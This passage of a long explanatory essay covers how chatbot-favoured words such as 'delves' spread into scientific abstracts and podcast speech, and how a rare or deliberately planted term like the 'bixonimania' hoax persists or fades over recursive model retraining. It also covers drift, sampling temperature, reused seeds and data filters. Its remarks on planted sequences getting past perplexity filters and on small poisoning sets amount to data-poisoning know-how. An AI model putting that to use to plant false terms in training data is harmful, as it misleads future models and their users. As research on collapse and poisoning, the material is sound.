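The ratio r is better for measuring excess use of rare words, and the gap δ is better for common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected (r = 28.0). The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted (δ = 0.052).

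Scientific vocabulary changes over time, but these changes were unusual. In 2021, at the height of pandemic research, 190 words passed the researchers' threshold for excess use, and nearly all related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words did, and nearly all were stylistic.

If chatbots caused an excess of 5.2% in "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Grouping words together gives a higher minimum, since an abstract counts if it contains any of them. A group of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common ones gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues concluded that chatbots had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share is probably higher, because authors can delete these words.

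The minimum was about 7% for Nature, Science and Cell, and 20% for Cureus, which published a paper citing the bixonimania preprint. It was 41% for papers on computation from China. These differences may partly reflect who notices and removes the odd words, not only who uses a chatbot.

The method can't distinguish a chatbot's "delves" from one typed by a scientist who had seen the word often. Kobak and colleagues expect people's own adoption of the words to be a much smaller and slower effect. If they are wrong, 13.5% is no longer a safe minimum.

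### From chatbots into speech

Speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted the words, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since expanded their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 737,083 hours of English-language podcasts, with episodes up to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns, and screened out scripted speech with a program trained on human ratings of hesitations and slips.

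The researchers first listed the words that ChatGPT favours by having GPT models polish texts written before ChatGPT's release and recording which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list for the early models.

To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out, they built a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, with weights that make it follow the use of "delve" before the release as closely as possible:

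ŷ_t = Σ_j w_j y_j,t

Here y_j,t is the share of episodes in month t that contain comparison word j, and the weights w_j are positive and add up to 1. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual share for "delve" and ŷ_t.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% above its control in science and technology podcasts (95% interval 22% to 63%). It was about 30% above its control in education and business, 9% above in a general sample, and slightly below in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined.

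Use of "delve" then fell, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below its control in science and technology and 35% below in the general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. The fall began around mid-2024, when GPT-4o became free to use and jokes and articles about "delve" as a sign of AI writing were spreading. Both may have contributed, since later GPT models stopped favouring the word and tended to remove it when they edited a text.

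Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". When the players described pictures aloud, they used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner, with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

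Players were randomly assigned which synonym they saw, so the chatbot's choice clearly caused the difference. But the experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether anyone was still saying "mug" a week later. The players also already knew both words, and using a familiar word slightly more often is a much smaller change than adopting a coined one. Nobody has run this experiment with an invented term.

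### Do people copy the words or read them out?

The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's word choice. It is less certain that this explains the change in podcasts, because a host can ask ChatGPT for an introduction or a list of questions and still sound relaxed. The screening program was about 90% accurate on test recordings. If a tenth of the episodes it passed were scripted with AI help, and "delve" became five times as common in those, the word's overall frequency would rise by 40% even if no host had picked up the word.

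That is a worst case, since most misclassified episodes probably had no AI help, especially in 2023. Removing the channels that used "delve" most often also changed the result little, so a few hosts reading ChatGPT scripts can't explain it. Some copying seems likely, but the podcast data can't show how much.

The 44% rise in speech and the 28-fold rise in abstracts aren't really comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that copying is a minor effect. An hour of conversation contains many more words than an abstract, so a larger share of episodes than of abstracts would have included "delve" before ChatGPT, which leaves less room for a big ratio.

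The later fall in spoken use of "delve" also doesn't show whether speakers had picked up the word or were reading it from AI drafts. Speakers who had picked it up might have dropped it to avoid sounding like a chatbot, which fits what sociolinguists know about words and group identity. But hosts who read from AI drafts would also have stopped saying it once newer models stopped writing it.

For a planted term, the difference would affect how long it lasts. If people only read out what models write, the term should fade from their speech when the models drop it. If they have adopted it, they can keep using it, and a developer who trains on their posts and transcripts will collect it as new human text. Yakura and colleagues argue more broadly that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for future models. A temporary rise in the use of one rare verb is weak support for that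 claim, although the words whose use stayed high give it somewhat more.

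## What repeated retraining does to a rare term by chance

A rare term can disappear over several generations of recursive retraining even if no reader, editor or filter rejects it, because each batch of new text is a finite sample and may happen not to contain the term. The evidence covers the loop's last step, repeated over many generations. It consists of mathematics and experiments in which researchers ran small models in closed loops, and hardly any of it involves a planted term.

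### What researchers mean by model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in 2023 and published their results in Nature in 2024. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), they were the first to define it formally. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, it mixes different kinds of content, and its output barely resembles the original text.

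The language experiment began by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Each later model was fine-tuned on text from the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the result was fairly mild. Perplexity on human text rose, fell back a little and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. The later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have given a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

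Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under three of them, a model collapses if its average error on human text rises at all, rises catastrophically, or keeps rising without limit. Under another four, it collapses if the variety of its output shrinks to nothing, rare content disappears, whole categories merge or vanish, or the model writes things with no basis in the original data. The eighth defines collapse as a change in how much a model gains from additional training data.

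Researchers can therefore disagree about the same graph. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, because the error had risen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

The definition that matters for a planted term is the loss of rare content, which barely changes average error. Suppose a term makes up one in ten million tokens and a model gives it a probability 100,000 times too low. The average loss per token rises by ln(100,000) divided by ten million, or about a millionth, which is too small for any ordinary test to detect.

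### Drift in a model that only counts words

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, solved the simplest case exactly. His model writes each word at random, in proportion to the word's share of the corpus and regardless of the words around it. Each word counts as one token. Say that a term has share p and that the model writes M tokens, which replace the whole corpus. The term's new share, p′, then has

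E[p′] = p and Var(p′) = p(1 − p)/M

The expected share stays the same because nothing favours or disfavours the term. This is neutral drift, as in Blythe's model of speakers who copy each other. The actual share moves at random, and the variance grows with every generation, at first by about p(1 − p)/M each time. The chance that the term is missing from the new corpus is

P(missing) = (1 − p)^M

A term that makes up one in ten million tokens is missing from a batch of 10 million tokens 37% of the time. In a batch of 100 million, the chance is only about 1 in 22,000. But a loss is permanent here, since the model gives a word it has never seen a probability of zero, and small risks add up over the generations. This table follows from Riis's model for a term that makes up a tiny part of the corpus:

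| Occurrences in the first corpus | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 generations | Lost after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 14% |

So a term with ten occurrences is almost perfectly safe for one generation, but has only about an even chance of lasting 27.

Most rare terms can vanish while the expected share stays constant, because the survivors become more common. A term that starts with one occurrence has a 16% chance of lasting ten generations, and terms that last that long have about six occurrences on average. Anyone who looked only at surviving terms would see growth and might attribute it to something about the words.

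Every term in this model eventually either vanishes or takes over the whole corpus. Its final share is therefore 0 or 1, which makes its expected final share equal to the probability that it takes over. Because the expected share stays constant, that probability equals the term's starting share, p. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports the same rule for language models in a fully synthetic loop.

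The rule makes more sense for a term's share among competing names for the same thing than for its share of the whole corpus, because no realistic corpus would contain only the word "bixonimania." If a planted name accounts for 5% of the references to something, drift alone gives it a 5% chance of eventually becoming the only name.

Replacing less of the corpus in each generation slows this process but doesn't change the term's chance of eventually vanishing. Under Riis's formula, replacing a fraction α of the text adds roughly α(2 − α) times as much variance per generation as replacing all of it, which is 44% as much for α = 0.25.

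### From single words to real text

Real models use context, which makes rare wording more fragile. Riis ran his loop on books by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin with a trigram model, which chooses each word based on the two before it. After 12 generations of full replacement, the three corpora had kept 41% to 47% of their original vocabulary but only 17% to 21% of their three-word sequences. When the model replaced a quarter of the text each generation, the corpora kept 83% to 86% of the vocabulary and 66% to 72% of the sequences.

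A coined word is partly in the position of those sequences, because it survives only if the model reproduces all its fragments in order.

Riis also ran a small pilot that is the closest thing in this research to a test of a planted term. He added rare spelling variants to the Austen corpus at a rate of 0.5% and put it through the same loop. After the first generation, the number of variants in active use fell and the standard spellings gained share. Rare words from the original text also disappeared.

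Drift should eliminate many of the variants, but it shouldn't make the standard spellings gain on average. Their gain might have been chance, or it might have come from the trigram model, which falls back on shorter contexts when the last two words don't appear together in its training data. This favours common words. In any case, a misspelling competes with an established spelling, while the name of an invented disease has no such competitor.

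Another difference from the word-counting model is that neural networks can give some probability to text they have never seen. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compared trained networks with exact drift. Two networks that generated sequences lost rare items more slowly than they would under drift, because they spread some probability over unseen items. An image generator lost them faster, because it concentrated on the most common types of image.

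A model can give an unseen item a little probability without having learned it, though. Gilestro notes that counting surviving rare items makes the sequence networks look less degraded than they are. Similarly, a model might give "bixonimania" a tiny probability just because it is one of countless possible strings of fragments, even if no trace of the planted text remains in its weights.

### Darwin after twelve generations

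Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how well drift predicts the loss of rare words. He trained trigram models on 30,000 tokens from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had each model generate the next corpus, and repeated this for 12 generations. In some runs, part of every new corpus was fresh text from the same book. He counted a word as rare if it wasn't among the 1,000 most frequent in the part of the book used for training. Coverage is the share of these rare words that a corpus contains, divided by the first corpus's share, so it starts at 1.

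For comparison, Le calculated what would happen if a program drew words at random from the previous corpus and added the same amount of fresh text. This prediction uses only word counts and is not fitted to the results.

| Text used for each generation | Rare-word coverage after 12 generations | Predicted by drift | Coverage from the fresh part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
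| 10% fresh | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 30% fresh | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 50% fresh | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| All earlier text kept | 1.00 | not calculated | not calculated |

The predictions were almost as good for a second book, Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with a largest error of 0.028 across all generations. Without fresh text, coverage fell to 0.20 and the writing became strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". With 30% fresh text, coverage settled at 0.75. The fresh text alone covered only 0.40, so the synthetic text still contained many rare words from earlier generations.

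This is strong evidence that sampling explains the loss in trigram models. The perfect match is less surprising than it looks, because a trigram model reproduces the word frequencies of its corpus quite faithfully. A small neural network that wrote one character at a time did much worse, with coverage falling to 0.04 after six generations without fresh text. Much of that loss came in the first generation, because the network misspelled most rare words. A coined word could be lost the same way if a model gets one of its fragments wrong.

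OPT-125m, the model from Shumailov's experiment, kept more rare words than drift predicts. Le restarted each generation from the original pretrained weights and fine-tuned it on the previous generation's text. After ten generations without fresh text, rare-word coverage was 0.59, compared with the predicted 0.33. The advantage built up after the first step, when coverage was 0.75, slightly below the predicted 0.78.

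The likely reason is that OPT-125m had learned many rare words in pretraining, and every generation got that knowledge back. Le tested this with research abstracts from 2023 to 2026, written after OPT's pretraining. In some series of models, each generation started from the pretrained weights, while in others it started from the previous generation's weights. Both kinds trained on 30% fresh text. In late generations, the models restarted from pretrained weights gave rare words about 1.6 times less probability than a model trained only on fresh text. The models that continued from earlier generations gave them about 2.3 times less, and the gap was still growing.

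Restarting from the old pretrained weights brings back many rare words, but it probably wouldn't help a newly planted term, because a model pretrained before the term appeared never learned it. Once a model has learned the term in pretraining, later versions built on the same weights could keep it even if it vanished from their fine-tuning text.

Coverage also measures only whether a word is present. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the number of examples in a rare category can stay stable or even grow while its most typical examples disappear. For "bixonimania", this would mean that the word persists after mentions of pink eyelids and blue light have disappeared.

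### Fresh text can rescue a word or dilute it

Le's fresh text came from the same book as the original corpus, so it kept bringing back the words that the models were losing. Fresh text will bring back a planted term only if people use the term, and will otherwise dilute it.

Let f be the fraction of each corpus that is fresh and h the term's share of the fresh text. If the model neither favours nor disfavours the term, its expected share in the next generation is

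p_(t+1) = (1 − f) p_t + f h

If people never use the term, h is zero and the expected share is multiplied by 1 − f each generation. With 30% fresh text, it falls to 70% of its starting value after one generation, 49% after two and about 3% after ten. With 10% fresh text, it takes between six and seven generations to halve. If people do use the term, the expected share moves towards h, whether h is above or below the starting share.

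Fresh text that contains the term raises h, even if it doesn't endorse the term. This includes news articles that expose bixonimania as a hoax and text written by people who picked up the term from a chatbot.

How much fresh text does it take to keep a rare word that people do use? Gilestro argues that the number of real samples matters, and not their share of the corpus. A word with share h in human text appears at least once in m fresh tokens with probability

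1 − e^(−mh)

If people use a word once in every 10 million tokens, a fresh sample of 10 million human-written tokens has a 63% chance of including it, and a sample of 30 million has a 95% chance. These chances are the same whether the models add one billion synthetic tokens or a hundred billion.

A word's count determines whether it comes back at all, and the fraction f determines how common it is afterwards. Gilestro sees the same rule in Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough at every model size. But a single occurrence in the corpus is not enough for a model to learn a term, and the fraction can also matter for learning, since Wei and colleagues found dilution in larger corpora.

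Overall variety is a poor guide to whether a single term survives. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items, ten real samples per generation kept 95% of the original diversity, measured as the chance that two random samples differ. That measure depends mostly on common items, while rare ones need fresh text on their own subject. When Gilestro drew a fixed number of real samples from just one of ten topics, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the samples were spread over all ten.

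### When the old text stays

All the models in which terms disappear permanently assume that new text replaces old text. On the web, new pages are mostly added to the old ones, and archives such as Common Crawl keep copies of pages that are no longer online.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two cases by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the first. Error on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new dataset replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier data. The result held for models with 9 million to 125 million parameters.

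In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the damage, but the error still rose gradually. Details such as glasses, which are the visual counterpart of rare words, also seemed to disappear from the output.

For a neutral term, a few lines of algebra show why keeping old text helps so much. Suppose that the original corpus has N tokens and every round adds N tokens written by the latest model. When the corpus consists of t batches, the term has share p_t. Its share in the next batch is p_t plus a sampling error e, with mean zero and variance p_t(1 − p_t)/N. The new batch makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the enlarged corpus, so

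p_(t+1) = p_t + e/(t + 1)

Dividing the error by t + 1 divides its variance by (t + 1)². Random movement can only lower the average value of p_t(1 − p_t), so its starting value, p(1 − p), gives an upper limit. Over any number of rounds,

total added variance < (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …) × p(1 − p)/N = (π²/6 − 1) × p(1 − p)/N

The factor in front is about 0.645. Full replacement adds more variance than this limit in its first generation alone. If a term occurs ten times in the original corpus, the limit means that its share typically moves by at most 25% of its starting value over its lifetime. With 1,000 occurrences, the figure is 2.5%. The term can't vanish, because its original occurrences stay in the corpus.

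A larger corpus isn't enough by itself. If developers discarded the old text but had each model write a bigger batch than the last, the sum would be 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. The term would drift more and more slowly but still end up lost or dominant. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried this with their language models, performance still got worse, though less quickly.

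Keeping old text also slows dilution. If 30% of each new batch is fresh text without the term and the rest is synthetic, the term's expected share takes 13 rounds to halve when old text is kept, compared with about two when each batch replaces it.

Developers may not be able to train on all the data they have kept. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested a version in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. The models' error was higher than with the full pool but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off. A rare term can easily be missing from one sample, but it remains in the pool and may appear in the next.

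The mathematical guarantees have conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a common way of fitting models avoids collapse when data accumulate, even as the original data become a vanishing share of the total. The proof requires standard assumptions, and the paper gives artificial examples in which they fail and collapse comes arbitrarily fast. The calculation for a rare term likewise depends on the model writing the term exactly as often as it occurs in the corpus.

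### How much does this threaten real training?

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from examples. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. Larger models could make the problem worse, although extremely large ones might reduce it. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate, well over 1% of the web is synthetic.

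Schaeffer and colleagues think most warnings of collapse rest on unrealistic assumptions. They argue that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that developers keep collecting more data and filtering it better. They also estimate that in a word-counting model with full replacement, the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the corpus and the variety of its content. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

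The point about deleting the internet is a good objection to experiments with full replacement, but it doesn't apply to Dohmatob and colleagues' result, which concerns mixtures of real and synthetic data. The two groups are partly discussing different problems, since a model can stop improving as its corpus grows without getting worse from one generation to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether synthetic text will change the value of additional data.

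Kazdan and colleagues found some support for both sides. A small amount of synthetic data reduced the error when real data were scarce, but any synthetic data increased it when real data were plentiful. Schaeffer also co-wrote that paper and the one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so the three optimistic papers are not independent.

A catastrophic breakdown looks unlikely on the evidence so far, as long as developers retain old text and keep adding new human writing. It is less certain how much synthetic text reduces the benefit of more data, because a result for regression may not apply to large language models.

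Neither side's argument gives much reason to expect rare terms to survive. The estimate of trillions of models is for when only one word is left. Under the same assumptions, a term with ten occurrences has a 50% chance of disappearing within 27 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect real models to lose some rare content, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. They also point out that research on accumulating data has focused on average error.

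### Fast losses from a reused random seed

The drift formulas assume that a model's answers are independent random samples. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that sharing or reusing a seed can violate this assumption. A seed is the starting number from which a computer produces its random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In vLLM, a program that many researchers use to run language models, setting a single seed for a batch of requests gives every request the same random draws. Using that seed again in the next generation repeats those draws.

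At each step, vLLM draws a random number q for every possible token and writes the token with the highest ratio of probability to q. For a single request, this gives each token exactly the right chance. But if a token with probability p has received the number x, its chance of winning is

e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

A token with a probability of 5% and an unusually low x of 0.01 has an 83% chance of being selected. With a shared seed, it has this advantage in every request. Fine-tuning on the resulting text then raises the token's probability. If that probability reaches 20% and the token draws the same x again, its chance of being selected is 96%.

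Liu and Han retrained StableLM-2-1.6B, an open model, for three generations under four different rules. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

| Seed rule | Unique sequences at the start | After 3 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all requests, reused every generation | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| One seed for all requests, new every generation | 0.981 | 0.955 |
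| Separate seeds, reused every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Separate seeds, new every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The fast loss occurred only when requests shared a seed and that seed was used again. Under those conditions, seven models from five families fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by the third generation. With a separate seed for each request, all seven stayed at 0.98 or above.

In the StableLM run, the repeated text grew out of a string of capitalised words that nobody had planted and that appeared in none of the prompts. Random sampling put the string into two of the first generation's texts, and by the third generation a phrase derived from it was in every sample. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed, the same trained model still opened 46% of its texts with the phrase, so the phrase had entered the weights.

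This would look like a very successful new expression, far beyond what neutral drift could produce in three generations. Using a new shared seed each time still weakens the protection that a large batch normally gives. In Liu and Han's simplified model, it makes the random variation in a rare token's share about a thousand times larger than with independent samples, so a batch of 2,100 texts fluctuates like a batch of about two. The M in Riis's formula therefore has to count independent draws, and near-identical texts contain far fewer of those than their length suggests.

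The effect didn't appear at a temperature of 0.7, and Liu and Han tested it only on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with one run per condition. Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models they tested became incoherent within three generations, though their counts of unique sequences still looked healthy.

Seed reuse has also affected at least one published collapse experiment. Liu and Han found that Kazdan and colleagues had sent batches of 64 identical empty prompts with shared seeds when they retrained Google's Gemma 2 model. In one released dataset, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. The copies may have made collapse under replacement look faster, but Liu and Han didn't rerun the experiment to check. The contrast between replacing and keeping old text doesn't depend on these copies, since Le's trigram models show it without the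 software that produced them.

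## What makes a term gain or lose ground between generations

The reused seeds that Liu and Han studied can make any wording more or less common, regardless of its meaning. Other steps in the loop consistently favour particular kinds of wording. This is selection, and unlike neutral drift, it changes a term's expected share. The evidence covers the loop's output, republication and training steps. Most of it comes from small models that researchers retrained in closed loops, and very little involves planted terms.

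A formula from Riis fits many of these steps. Suppose that a model writes word a with probability p(a), and that a text containing the word then has a chance w(a) of entering the public record. The word's share of published text is

q(a) = p(a) w(a) / Σ_b p(b) w(b)

When writers can use either of two words, each generation multiplies the odds of the first against the second by the ratio of their chances of being kept. If editors keep 90% of the texts with the first word and all of the texts with the second, the first word's odds fall by 10% per generation and by about 65% over ten generations. People probably wouldn't notice so small a difference in a single generation.

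### Low temperature favours the leading term

Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the probabilities a model has learned, while lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. For two rival terms with shares p and 1 − p, a temperature of T divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T, so a temperature of 0.8 multiplies them by 1.25. The next model learns the new shares, and sampling from it at 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25 again. After n generations, they are 1.25^n times their original value.

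| Starting share | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 78% | 98% |
| 40% | 38% | 22% | 2% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.01% | practically none |

A larger corpus protects against drift but doesn't help here. Fresh text helps more. In the table, synthetic text replaces the whole corpus each generation. If instead 30% of each corpus is fresh text, in which people use the term 40% of the time, the term's share levels off at about 30%.

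A term doesn't need a majority to gain share, as long as it is more common than each rival. A term that starts at 40% against six rivals at 10% each rises to 49% after one generation and 92% after five.

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling ranks the possible tokens, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 95%, and removes the rest. If a term has a 4% chance and its only rival has 96%, the rival reaches the limit by itself and the term disappears at once. Temperature alone would have left the term with about 2%.

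Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured how temperature affected the vocabulary of a small model that continued the openings of professional biographies. At low temperatures, the model's vocabulary was much less varied than the human originals'. It was nearly as varied at 0.9 and more varied at 1.2.

### A term can be rare overall and still be in the lead

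The shares in these examples are local shares, not shares of all text. A planted name may make up one in a hundred million words of a corpus and still be the only name for the thing it refers to, in which case low temperature favours it.

Riis proves a version of this at temperature zero, where the model always writes the most probable continuation. If two continuations follow the same context, the less common one disappears, but phrases that never share a context can coexist in any proportion, even 1% to 99%. The proof assumes an unlimited corpus, so it leaves out the risk that a rare phrase is missing from the next sample by chance.

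How likely a term is to appear in a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt. When a user describes sore eyes, "bixonimania" competes with conjunctivitis and allergies, which the chatbot suggested first in Osmanovic Thunström's test. The term has hardly any competition if the user has already typed it.

The word's fragments show the same split. In the earlier example, a model began the word with "bix" in one of every 10,000 answers about sore eyes, then completed it 68% of the time. If each fragment has only one alternative, then at a temperature of 0.8 the model completes the word 78% of the time but starts it in only about one of every 100,000 answers. Unprompted use therefore falls from about 7 in 100,000 answers to fewer than 1, although the model is more likely to finish the word once it starts. If this continued over several generations, models might still recognise a planted term long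 after they had stopped using it unprompted.

Retraining can also shift the balance between conflicting claims about a term. If 60% of a model's answers describe bixonimania as real and 40% as fake, repeatedly sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and retraining on the output moves the answers towards "real", even if nobody publishes anything more to support that claim.

### The pull of a model's existing biases

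A model also starts each round of training with probabilities of its own. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) explains their effect over time using the theory of iterated learning, which describes chains of learners who each learn from the one before. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner has the same prior expectations and combines them with the data by the rules of probability, the chain ends up reflecting those expectations, wherever it started. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) notes that learners are eventually taught nothing they don't already know.

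A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that a learner's expectations count for as much as c earlier examples, in which the term had share m. The learner then sees N new examples in which the term has share p_t. The expected share in its own output is

p_(t+1) = (N p_t + c m) / (N + c)

This is the formula for adding fresh text, except that the learner's expectations replace the fresh text. If N is 100, c is 10 and m is 5%, a term with a 50% share falls to 46% after one generation and about 22% after ten. A term that starts at zero rises towards 5%. So a name that models tend to produce, such as Elena Vasquez, can become common without anyone planting it.

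If a model's pretraining predates a newly coined word, m is close to zero and the chain tends to lose the word. Chazelle and Wang show that a slight, steady increase in the amount of training can prevent this kind of loss. This is consistent with the formula, in which a larger N gives expectations less weight.

Iterated learning can also create patterns that were absent at the start. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a 2021 simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small neural networks each. The networks more easily learned the meanings of words like "most", where a statement stays true if its description gets broader. For example, if most guests sang loudly, then most guests sang. The chain started from random meanings and produced words of this kind.

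Language models don't follow the rules of probability exactly, so it is uncertain how well the 2007 proof applies to them. Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that the proof applies if a model that learns from examples in its input approximates those rules, and that repetition then steadily amplifies the model's biases. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) concludes that text in such a loop gradually comes to suit models' preferences rather than people's.

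Guo and colleagues also tested the theory by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages at a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on those passages. In the LLaMA-2 chain, the share of regular verb forms rose steadily from 62% to 87%, and the use of irregular forms dropped by 43%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" lasted until the tenth. Rare sentence patterns lost far more of their variety than common ones.

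Lower temperatures sped up the changes. Regular forms reached 92% at a temperature of 0.5 and 81% at 1.0. A temperature of 1.0 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so something else must have caused the rise to 81%. The models' own biases are a plausible cause, though nucleus sampling could also have contributed.

Guo and colleagues' results are suspiciously tidy. They report that all five of their predictions came true with very large effects. The effects are so large partly because they divided each change by the variation between runs, which was small, and had only five runs per condition. In the abstract, they also present an R² of 0.94 as the match between models and people in how fast rare forms disappear, but according to the graph's caption, it measures how well a straight line fits the models' data alone. The slopes for models and people are still similar, at −8.0 and −7.2.

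The theory was also supposed to predict the order in which kinds of sentence pattern disappear. One table puts syntactic patterns in the middle and marks the prediction as confirmed, but in the results morphological patterns are in the middle. Guo and colleagues treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as a sign of narrowing. This exponent measures how steeply frequency drops from the most common words to the rarest, so a lower value normally means a more even spread. The vocabulary also halved, from 28,412 words to 14,209, which is much clearer evidence that the text narrowed. I would trust the direction of these results more than their size.

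They suggest that a planted term's form affects how well it survives. A coined verb with an ordinary "-ed" ending should last longer than one with an unusual past tense, and a deliberate misspelling should lose to the standard spelling. Neither prediction has been tested directly in these models, though Riis's spelling variants lost ground in a much simpler model.

Existing associations between words can also grow stronger. Proskurina and colleagues retrained their small model for five rounds on biographies it had generated, and measured how much its accuracy at recognising professions differed between men and women. When each biography began with 30 tokens of human text, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When the model wrote entire biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell back to 13.5. A broader measure of social bias increased in both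 cases. A planted claim that fits a stereotype might grow stronger in the same way, but the amplification is not steady.

### Filters that select familiar text

Developers usually filter synthetic text before training on it. Le tested how different filters affect rare words, using the same trigram models and books as in his drift experiments. Each model wrote 60,000 tokens, and the filter kept the half with the best-scoring sentences. The table shows rare-word coverage after 12 generations without fresh text, as a share of the starting level.

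| What the filter kept | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (no filter) | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A random half | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Text the model itself found likeliest | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text a reference model found likeliest | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Text that best matched human word sequences | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Text with more rare words | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Le trained the reference model on a separate part of the same book, so its probability estimates came entirely from human writing. Filtering with it still eliminated nearly all the rare words, because the most predictable human sentences contain few of them. Selecting for similarity to human text also made the models worse at predicting human text. On Darwin, perplexity grew by a factor of 11 with the reference model's filter and 108 with the filter that matched word sequences, compared with 7.7 with no filter.

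The filter for rare words kept many more of them, but perplexity grew by a factor of 12. Le explains that the filter also kept the mistakes around those words. Such a filter might preserve the name of a planted disease in sentences that no longer make sense.

Le's trigram models gave their own sentences very similar likelihoods, so filtering by likelihood had little effect. With the neural network OPT-125m, the same method greatly reduced variety. After ten generations, rare-word coverage was 0.05, compared with 0.57 for a random half, and there were 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940.

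These results seem to contradict Meeus and colleagues, whose planted sequences got past perplexity filters. One likely reason is the length of the text a filter scores. In the earlier example, a coined word raised the perplexity of a 500-token page from 20 to about 21, but in a 20-token sentence the same word raises it from 20 to about 42. A filter that ranks sentences will therefore penalise a strange word much more than a filter that ranks pages. Le's filters also discarded half the text in every generation, whereas a filter meant only to remove junk can be much less strict.

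Selection can also work against typical model wording. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes a filter that uses an AI-writing detector to choose training data, picking texts more often the more human they look. In the experiments, two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, were retrained on mixtures of human and synthetic text, and a model counted as collapsed if the synthetic text made it worse than training on human text alone. Le thinks the method works because it penalises features that models overuse. If so, it should limit the spread of words like "delve" and names like Elena Vasquez. A planted word that models don't overuse would be less affected, unless it appears mainly in text that looks machine-written.

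### Typical text and text that meets a standard

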